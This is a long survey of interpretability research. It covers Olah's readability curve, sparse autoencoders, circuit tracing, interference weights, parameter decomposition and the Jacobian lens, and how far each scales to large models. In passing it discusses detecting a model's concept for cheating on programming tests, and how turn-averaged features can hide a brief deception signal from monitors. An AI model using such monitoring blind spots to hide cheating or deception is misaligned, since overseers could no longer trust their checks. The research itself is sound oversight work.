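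The last comparison is about strength rather than size, because InceptionV1 classifies images better than AlexNet but has only 6.8 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's roughly 60 million. The two also differ in architecture, so we can't tell from the comparison what made the concepts clearer.

Olah offered several explanations besides lack of capacity. Small networks trained on easy datasets may overfit, which means learning details of particular training images that match no general concept. The weaker models may have more superposition. Or the pattern may be peculiar to vision, or to the models he happened to study. He suspected a mixture. The difference matters for design because a better tool could separate clear concepts that overlap, but no tool can extract clear concepts from a model whose concepts are confused.

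Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, found the evidence weak for another reason. In a review under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he argued that a neuron can seem to match a human concept while nobody knows how the network constructs it. When researchers search widely enough for the image that activates a neuron most, they get bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. He added that even clear concepts may be hard to recover. People easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the brain's wiring.

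### A test on image classifiers

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people could predict what a single unit responds to. Crowd workers saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. In one version of the task the example images were photographs, and in the other they were synthetic images that an algorithm had generated to raise or lower the unit's activation.

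The nine models ranged in size from InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the paper) to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

When shown photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs scored slightly worse. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to interpret with photographs and were harder to interpret with synthetic images. Training on 400 million images may have made the later layers easier to interpret but the early layers harder.

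The 80% score overstates how well people understood the units, because the test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance.

The task examines only one unit at a time, so a clear concept spread across several units would score badly. It also tests what activates a unit, not what the network does with that activation. The version that uses synthetic images may favour InceptionV1, the oldest model, because researchers had developed the methods for making those images largely on it. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the main settings for each model but could not revisit every choice.

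The study also has no model weaker than InceptionV1, so it can't test the improvement in interpretability that Olah described from AlexNet onward. Image classifiers roughly caught up with people on ImageNet in about 2015, which would put several of the nine models near the top of his curve, where he expected the improvement to stop. The results are compatible with the curve, but they contradict the simpler hope that scaling up a model or its data is enough to make its units readable.

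### The valley in language models

Neel Nanda doubted that the valley exists for language. In the exchange that prompted *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he said that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The person who went on to write the post replied that one-layer transformers might count as simple models, with today's large ones still on the slope down into the valley. The graph's horizontal axis has no scale, so the curve can be made to fit both results, but for the same reason it doesn't predict either of them.

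One commenter had found a tiny network for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) very clean. They suggested that the kind of input matters, since text arrives as separate symbols, which suit tidy algorithms, while an image model needs many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Olah thought superposition was the main influence in language models, whose features tend to be active much less often than those of vision models.

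Another commenter proposed plotting the total amount of ability that people can interpret, instead of how readable the model is overall. Suppose researchers understand all ten things a tiny model can do, and 200 of the 1,000 things a large one can do. The share falls from 100% to 20%, but the amount grows twentyfold. The larger model may be better for someone who wants to change one well-understood behaviour, but it is worse for someone who needs to know everything a change will affect.

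Several studies have since compared language models of different sizes, with mixed results. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Limiting each probe to a few neurons showed how widely a model spreads a feature. On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature. Some features acquired dedicated neurons as models grew, others split into narrower ones, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern. The average improvement therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a particular concept becomes easier to understand.

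OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* found the opposite trend in automatic explanations. GPT-4 described what activates a neuron, and a model then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The scores for these predictions fell sharply as the explained model grew, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024). One possible reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, is that neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

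A layer with unreadable neurons can still contain readable directions, so low neuron scores don't show that the concepts are confused. In one layer of the explained model, neurons scored 0.147 on average, but a search for directions that GPT-4 could explain well found ones that scored 0.718. The search optimised for that score, which inflates it, but the result still shows that readable directions exist.

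Studies of features rather than neurons tend to get better results in larger models. *SAIF* (2025) used SAEs to study how models follow instructions, such as a request for a French translation. In a Gemma model with two billion parameters, a dictionary of about 16,000 entries yielded almost no interpretable features, although one of 65,000 worked well. In models with eight and nine billion parameters, even the smallest dictionaries yielded interpretable features. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) used activations to choose and set up new vocabulary entries for languages whose words a model splits into many tokens. Across four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, the method generally saved more tokens in larger models, but the 4-billion model was an exception.

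These results fit Olah's view that superposition causes much of the difficulty in understanding language models, since neurons become harder to explain as models grow while some features become easier to extract. But they are weak evidence that concepts become easier to understand in larger models. *SAIF* compared models from different families on a narrow task, and the vocabulary study measured how useful the activations were, not whether people could understand them.

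### More room, but more to fit in

A wider network has more dimensions, so it can represent the same features with less overlap. But it also learns features that a narrower network would have missed, and these take up the extra dimensions.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out which features a network gains as it widens. They began with a simplified linear network that learns several tasks at once, and gave each feature a utility:

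utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the loss on that task

They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose 95% of the data is arithmetic and 5% is pirate speech, and that each task's successive features reduce its loss by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by these shares, the first four arithmetic features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The most useful pirate feature has a utility of 0.05, so a network of width four learns nothing about pirate speech. A network of width five learns that feature too, because the fifth arithmetic feature has a utility of only 0.04. Training the narrower network for longer on the same mixture doesn't help, since the ranking stays the same.

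Smaller networks learn something from a rare example, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before the next rare example arrives. A wide network has already learned the common tasks well, so they produce only weak gradients and the rare feature lasts long enough to build up.

Huang and colleagues checked this in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two invented tasks, modular addition and comparing tokens by a hidden order, into the pretraining text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. In a model with 20 million parameters, gradients from ordinary text often pointed partly along the direction for learning the comparison task, so they interfered with learning it. In a model with a billion parameters, the two directions were almost perpendicular.

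The models that learned the comparison task represented the hidden order along a single direction, and larger models represented it better. This resembles Olah's climb, in which extra capacity produces a clean concept. In the theory, however, a small network omits a rare feature, whereas in Olah's explanation of the valley it learns a confused one instead. The simplified network also can't show superposition, because it has as many dimensions as features. The researchers knew which structures to look for because they had designed the tasks, and they didn't measure how hard it would be for someone else to find or understand those structures.

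Features in a larger model may interfere with each other more or less than in a smaller one, depending on how quickly the number of features grows and how rare the new ones are. Nobody has a reliable count of the features in a real model, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a model with 1,000 dimensions has 5,000 features, each present in 1% of inputs. About 50 are active at once, or one for every 20 dimensions. A larger model with 10,000 dimensions has 200,000 features, each present in 0.1% of inputs. That is 20 features per dimension instead of five, but only about 200 are active at once, or one for every 50 dimensions. The larger model would have less interference on a typical input, so each active feature could be easier to read, but there would be 40 times as many features to find and label.

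### Do strong models learn the same concepts?

If strong models all learned the same concepts, researchers could study one and apply the lessons to the next. This would help most with designing architectures, when the new model has no trained parameters to inspect. Labels would also be more useful, because they might carry over from one model to another.

Some structures do recur across models. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a circuit that Olah's team found in many image classifiers, which detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combines the results. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposes more broadly that as networks improve, they increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, even when one network handles images and another text. The measured agreement between vision and language models rose with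 the models' ability but reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. The paper leaves open whether that score reflects a strong match with some noise or a weak match.

Models can also agree on how similar concepts are without being easy to interpret. Suppose one network represents cats as (1, 0) and dogs as (0, 1), and another represents them as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between cats and dogs is the same in both networks, but each neuron in the first stands for one animal, while both neurons in the second respond to both animals. A researcher who had labelled the first network's neurons would have to work out how to rotate one set of activations into the other before reusing the labels.

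Zimmermann and colleagues tested the related idea that models whose decisions resemble people's should be easier for people to interpret, but found no such relationship when photographs served as examples. Models can also reach the same behaviour by different mechanisms, as with attention sinks. Convergence may help researchers guess which concepts a new model will contain, but they still have to find those concepts in the model.

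### Concepts that people don't have

Olah expected that as models surpass human ability, their concepts would take more and more effort to understand but be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them. In a comment under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, had some concepts that human players lack. He had seen a mild version of this in ordinary image classifiers, from which he learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. Filan noted in his review that people had learned new ideas about Go from the moves of such programs but, as far as he knew, nothing from their internals.

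AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to that program, learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations. A system can thus be far better than people at a task and still share many of their concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero doesn't share with humans. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the network's activations along the line of play AlphaZero chose with its activations along lines it rejected. They then searched for a direction in the activations, using as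 few neurons as possible, along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected lines at every step. This gave them candidate concepts without anyone having to name them first.

The researchers first tested whether each candidate concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and measuring its play on new ones. They then tested whether the concept was new by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction better than patterns from human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 would pass both.

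Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
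| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was tiny and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just got used to AlphaZero's strange moves, rather than learning a particular concept. The researchers controlled for a similar problem in the machine students by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. No grandmasters studied random positions, so the human results can't rule out this explanation.

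The concepts also seem only moderately unfamiliar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster would have chosen at once. The advance weakens the pawn structure, which later makes a queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, but using it to prepare a long-term sacrifice that human principles discourage is new. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, so they may have discarded the most unfamiliar ones. The results therefore don't show what share of unfamiliar concepts people could learn.

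Even for the concepts they kept, the researchers struggled to say exactly what the examples had in common. The grandmasters may have learned to use an idea that nobody could define. That is enough to improve someone's chess, but a developer deciding whether to strengthen or suppress a concept needs to know what it covers. A list of examples might substitute for a label if it also showed where the concept stops applying.

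Another chess study offers weaker evidence of drift. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones, and they describe the deeper representations as alien. However, a concept that is hard to detect may still be present in another form, or the later layers may have dropped it after using it to choose a move. The study also compares layers within one model, so it doesn't show that stronger models are more alien.

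### Has anyone confirmed the curve?

The claim that the simplest models are easy to understand is the only secure one, since people can plainly read a linear regression. The claim that models then become harder to understand is based on informal observations of image models and doesn't seem to hold for very small transformers. Some measurements in language models support the claim that concepts become clearer again as models improve, and others contradict it, depending partly on whether researchers study neurons or features. AlphaZero's concepts support the claim that a superhuman system can have useful concepts unfamiliar to experts, but not that such concepts become dominant as systems improve further.

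In a better test, researchers would train one architecture at many sizes on the same data and extract features equally thoroughly from each model. People would then predict when those features are active, including on inputs that activate them only moderately. The researchers would also need to compare the same concepts at every size, because otherwise a larger model could score worse just because it had learned more difficult subjects.

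A language model may not have a single position on the curve, because it can be superhuman at recalling facts and poor at a rare language. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it could have a clean feature for a common task and none for a rare one. If so, developers can't judge from a model's size whether its concepts are clear enough for design, and have to check the particular concept they want to change.

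## Whether decomposition methods can cover a large model

Developers need a tool that can find a concept before they can check it. A decomposition method splits a model's activations or parameters into parts that people can study one at a time. An SAE, for example, splits activations into features from a learned dictionary. A method covers a large model only if developers have enough compute to run it, its parts include the concepts they care about, and the parts together behave like the original model. Developers who want to change a computation must also know how the parts combine to carry it out.

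### The dictionaries of 2024

Until 2024 researchers had mostly trained SAEs on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the real ones. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

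Many dictionary entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead entries rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million entries live.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the usual sparsity penalty and instead kept the k most active entries for each token, setting the rest to zero. This removed the shrinkage that the penalty causes. With two further changes to the training, only 7% of the entries stopped activating, compared with up to 90% without any precautions.

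Both groups found scaling laws: the training loss or reconstruction error falls predictably as the SAE gets more compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of dictionary entries times the number of training tokens. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the tokens needed to finish training grew with the number of entries to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of entries therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute.

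Larger language models are also harder to decompose. Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that a larger model needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and that its error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, but GPT-3's is 12,288. A dictionary of 16 million entries for activations of that width would have about 410 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3, and would cover only one of GPT-3's 96 layers. Training an SAE takes far fewer tokens than pretraining a language model, so the compute required doesn't rise in proportion to the number of parameters. But both 2024 projects decomposed a single layer, and covering every layer this way would take much more compute.

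### How rare a concept can be

A dictionary has room for only so many concepts, and training fills it with those that reduce the error most, which tend to be common ones. Templeton and colleagues looked for features that stood for individual cities, chemical elements, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each one appeared in the training data. A dictionary had about an even chance of containing a concept when

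frequency of the concept ≈ 1 / number of live entries

The largest Claude dictionary has an even chance of including a concept that comes up about once in 12 million tokens. Suppose a model has a concept for one particular way of cheating on a programming test, and it comes up once in a billion tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have an even chance of including it, more than 80 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary had. It would be about 60 times as large as GPT-4's dictionary. If the trend for training tokens continued, training it would take about 14 times as many tokens as GPT-4's dictionary did, and roughly 850 times as much compute. This estimate is crude. Gao and colleagues note that the trend must break at some point, and the rule relating a concept's frequency to dictionary size was measured on cities and foods, so it may not hold for ways of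 cheating.

Developers could use a smaller dictionary if they trained it on selected text. If the same cheating comes up once in 100,000 tokens of programming tests, a dictionary trained only on those tests might need just 100,000 live entries. However, developers would first have to suspect that the model cheats on programming tests, and anyone who already has examples of the cheating could train a probe instead.

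Later work applied SAEs to other models. Goodfire used them on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and Anthropic used SAE features in its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The Qwen3 dictionaries by He and colleagues are much smaller than those from 2024. Much of the newer research changes the method instead of enlarging the dictionary, partly because a larger dictionary alone doesn't remove all the error.

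### Error that larger dictionaries leave behind

Gao and colleagues fitted GPT-4's reconstruction error as the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the other depends only on how many entries may be active at once. An error of 1 would be no better than guessing the average activations every time. With 128 active entries, their formula gives these values:

| Entries in the dictionary | Part that shrinks | Part that stays | Total error |
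|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 16 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.022 | 0.177 | 0.199 |

At 16 million entries, more than three quarters of the error is the part that adding entries can't remove. Allowing more entries to be active at once lowers this part somewhat, but usually makes the results harder to read. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining error could be unstructured noise, or structure in the activations that an SAE can't express. Noise would be harmless, but structure that the model uses would matter a great deal, and the size of the error can't show which it is.

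A more direct test is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model. When the researchers did this at one layer of GPT-4, the quality of its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By an older measure, the same dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. That measure's baseline is the model with the layer's activations set to zero, which damages it so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

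Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute. The 10% figure therefore makes the reconstruction sound worse than it is. Even so, the reconstruction is missing some of what GPT-4 learned in the last 90% of its training, possibly including the advanced abilities that developers most want to understand.

### Concepts that form curves

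An SAE assumes that each concept is a direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that form curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week (McGrath's example), temperatures and years all follow smooth curves. The model uses this structure, since its answers changed smoothly when the researchers gradually moved the activations from one value towards the next.

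Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plainer account of the same work, distinguishes three ways in which an SAE can represent such a curve:

- **Compact capture:** a few entries act as coordinates for the whole curve.
- **Shattering:** each stretch of the curve has its own entry, such as one for each day.
- **Dilution:** many entries cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

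Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of the Llama model and found dilution, in which rebuilding a curve took many more dictionary entries than the curve has dimensions. For temperature, one entry was active at the cold end and another at the hot end. For years, some entries tracked the last digit and others the decade.

The reconstruction preserves the geometry, but examining entries one at a time doesn't reveal it. A larger dictionary may also use its extra entries to split the same curve into shorter pieces, so the number of live entries could overstate the number of concepts found.

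This matters for design when a developer steers a model. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). To change Monday to Thursday, the developer might add the Thursday direction, which gives (0.10, 0.43). The result points exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half as far from the centre as any of the days. The developer could have reached Thursday by moving along the circle, but no single entry describes the circle.

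Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the curves afterwards by grouping entries by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other. This method found the curves for temperature and colour, and a curve nobody had looked for that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call the method a workaround because entries that respond to several unrelated things disrupt the grouping.

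### Circuit tracing, step by step

Even a complete dictionary would only list what is present at one layer. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to show how features produce one another and, eventually, the answer. It relies on cross-layer transcoders, which Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes as a way to characterise processing across layers and token positions. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts what a part of the network will output instead of rebuilding its input. The method has six steps:

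1. Train the transcoder to imitate the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each block that process every token separately. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Choose a prompt and run the original model on it. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed, and add correction terms so that the output matches exactly.
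3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Discard the features and connections that hardly affect the answer. The result is an attribution graph.
5. Read the labels of the remaining features and group those that play the same part.
6. Change a group of features in the original model, and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

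Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person 75 working weeks and give satisfying insight into about 250 of them.

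The correction terms make the graph's output exact, but they are themselves unexplained, so the graph has a gap wherever a path runs through them. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also leaves out why the model attended to one word and not another. Each graph describes only one prompt, so a developer who changes the circuit for Dallas still doesn't know what else depends on it.

### Interference weights

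Researchers would like to read the connections between features from a model's weights, because the weights are the same for every prompt and could give a general account. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that superposition makes this difficult, and that Anthropic studied individual prompts mainly to avoid this problem.

Two features with unrelated meanings can still be connected. Suppose an early feature writes the arithmetic direction, (1, 0), into the residual stream, and a later one reads along the pirate direction, (−0.5, 0.87). The dot product of the two directions, −0.5, is the virtual weight between the features, which is the direct effect of the first on the second. The negative weight makes it look as if arithmetic suppresses pirate speech, even if no such circuit exists. A virtual weight that is useless to the model's behaviour or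 makes it worse is called an interference weight.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a real but very small transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave them about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the model's parameter count.

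One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest weight in the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse, but other paths outweigh it, so the model still predicts "E".

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output, and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Large weights were often useless, and some important ones were small. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but weights of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

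Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, but it left about 99 million to explain in a model with 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers cut the number of virtual weights to roughly the number of original parameters, the model performed much worse. They estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% account for 99%, though these figures don't account for how removals interact.

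The researchers suspect that ranking the weights better would not help much, and that the model needs to be divided into different parts. For example, the weights between individual words might reduce to a few simple rules between languages or parts of speech. Their measurements also require too much computation to apply throughout a frontier model.

### Decomposing the parameters

Goodfire has tried splitting a model's parameters into parts instead of its activations. This suits deliberate design because training changes parameters. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reported that an early method required too much compute and was very sensitive to its settings, and introduced one that needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) then applied a stricter version, called VPD, to a whole language model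 with four layers and 67 million parameters.

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece measures how strongly the direction v is present in the incoming activations and outputs the direction u, scaled by that amount. A second network estimates how much each piece matters for each token, from 0 to 1. The pieces are trained so that only a few matter at a time and the output stays nearly the same when any combination of the others is partly or wholly removed.

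Testing every combination of pieces to remove is impossible, so VPD tries random combinations and searches for those that do the most damage. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for "matey" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unimportant in a weaker test. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so VPD counts both as important.

The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 on average for each token. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be". Most pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, which activation-based methods have handled poorly. When the researchers gave VPD up to eight times as much capacity, it used about the same number of pieces, while transcoders kept splitting their features. The researchers also edited the parameters by hand, which changed how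 the model predicts emoticons in the way they intended.

The original model's loss was 2.71. With each piece scaled by its estimated importance, the loss was 2.99, a level the model had reached after 9.4% of its training. With random partial removals, it was 2.84, equivalent to 27% of training. Braun and colleagues compare this favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, since they decomposed every layer and OpenAI decomposed only one. But a four-layer model has far fewer capabilities to lose than GPT-4. The measure is also very sensitive near the end of training. Leaving out only the remainder raised the loss by 0.01, which was equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute.

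The decomposition also fails under a determined search for supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the model's output. The divergence between the decomposed and original outputs, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some of these pieces therefore matter in certain combinations, although the researchers argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack.

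A forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many parameters as the largest model in the paper, so that claim is still a prediction.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens avoids having to learn a dictionary by using the model's existing vocabulary as one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the lens to identify which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to say, now or later.

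It improves on the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step directly to a middle layer. That works poorly in early layers, because later ones transform the activations. Suppose that, on average, later layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), and that (1, 0) is the final layer's direction for "Texas". The logit lens would look up (0, 1) and return some unrelated word. The Jacobian lens applies the average transformation first:

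J = average of (change in the final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

word scores = W × normalise(J × h)

Here h is the list of activations, W holds the vocabulary's output weights, and each layer has a single matrix J. The average covers many token positions in 1,000 prompts, far less data than the 40 billion tokens used to train GPT-4's dictionary.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer", and when the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

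The lens never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To see how much that part matters, the researchers divided each concept's representation into a portion made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens portion held 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

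This is strong evidence that the lens finds what the model is ready to report, but a model can use information without being ready to report it. Claude used the correct tense when it continued a story set in the past, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. A developer could therefore use the lens to find a hidden intention, but couldn't use it to rule one out.

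The same paper used the finding to design a training method. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train it on the ethical behaviour itself. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Removing the corresponding lens directions largely reversed the improvement, so the researchers' explanation of why the method worked is plausible.

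Outside tests have given mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B and judged the lens useful but limited. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that the lens did worse than the logit lens, but used at most 150 text sequences and a much older and smaller model.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives every token position equal weight, although some positions add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group, and learns how to combine the matrices, mostly by discarding groups that give poor readings. It also calculates gradients with less noise and filters out spurious words. In the researchers' tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they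 present the work as preliminary. The lens also still reads single layers through a list of words.

### The largest models tested

The methods that try to explain the most about a model have worked only on the smallest models. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of the commercial models in this table.

| Method | Largest model with published results | What the method covered there |
|---|---|---|
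| Sparse autoencoders | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in the scaling studies, and later Claude Opus 4.6 in an audit | Common features at one layer in the scaling studies |
| Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt at a time |
| Virtual weights | One-layer model, 2.9 million parameters | Every connection between the chosen parts |
| Parameter decomposition | Four-layer model, 67 million parameters | All the weight matrices except those for the vocabulary |
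| Jacobian lens | Claude Opus 4.6, for some of the tests | Concepts that the model is ready to put into words |

Among open models, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes lenses for a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, while the public demonstration of the J++ lens uses a model with 27 billion. Developers of large models can use these tools to find concepts that may be involved in a behaviour, but they can't yet use them to list everything that a change to the model will affect.

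### Long transcripts

The number of activations to examine also grows with the length of a model's task. If an AI agent takes 200 turns of 1,000 tokens each, and an SAE has 100 active entries per token, a single layer produces 20 million active entries. Most of them concern grammar or particular words, and another transcript of the same length would produce just as many to examine.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced the number of readings by averaging the activations over each turn and training an SAE on the averages. In the example, this would leave 20,000 readings. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The most active entries of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top entry of the SAE trained on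 averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of SAE and preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When picking the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often reflect exact words. The averaged features remained useful on turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

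But averaging can hide brief events. If a feature for deception is active at strength 5 on 10 tokens of a 1,000-token turn, it averages 0.05 over the turn, while a feature active at strength 1 on every token averages 1. The ordinary SAE would still show the deception feature at strength 5, but somebody would have to find those 10 readings among the 20 million.

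## Using AI systems to do the interpreting

The largest Claude dictionary has about 12 million live entries, all for one layer. If a person needed five minutes to read an entry's strongest examples and write a label, labelling them all would take a million hours, or 500 people working full-time for a year. Circuits take longer to interpret, at a few hours per prompt. Developers could therefore have enough computing power to run a method but too few people to read its output.

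According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thought people could understand a whole network if they were willing to inspect every neuron, though the resulting description might be as long as the source code of the Linux kernel. Olah's readability curve falls beyond human level, but Hubinger thought this was only because it assumes a human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person assisted by AI systems, readability might keep rising or level off.

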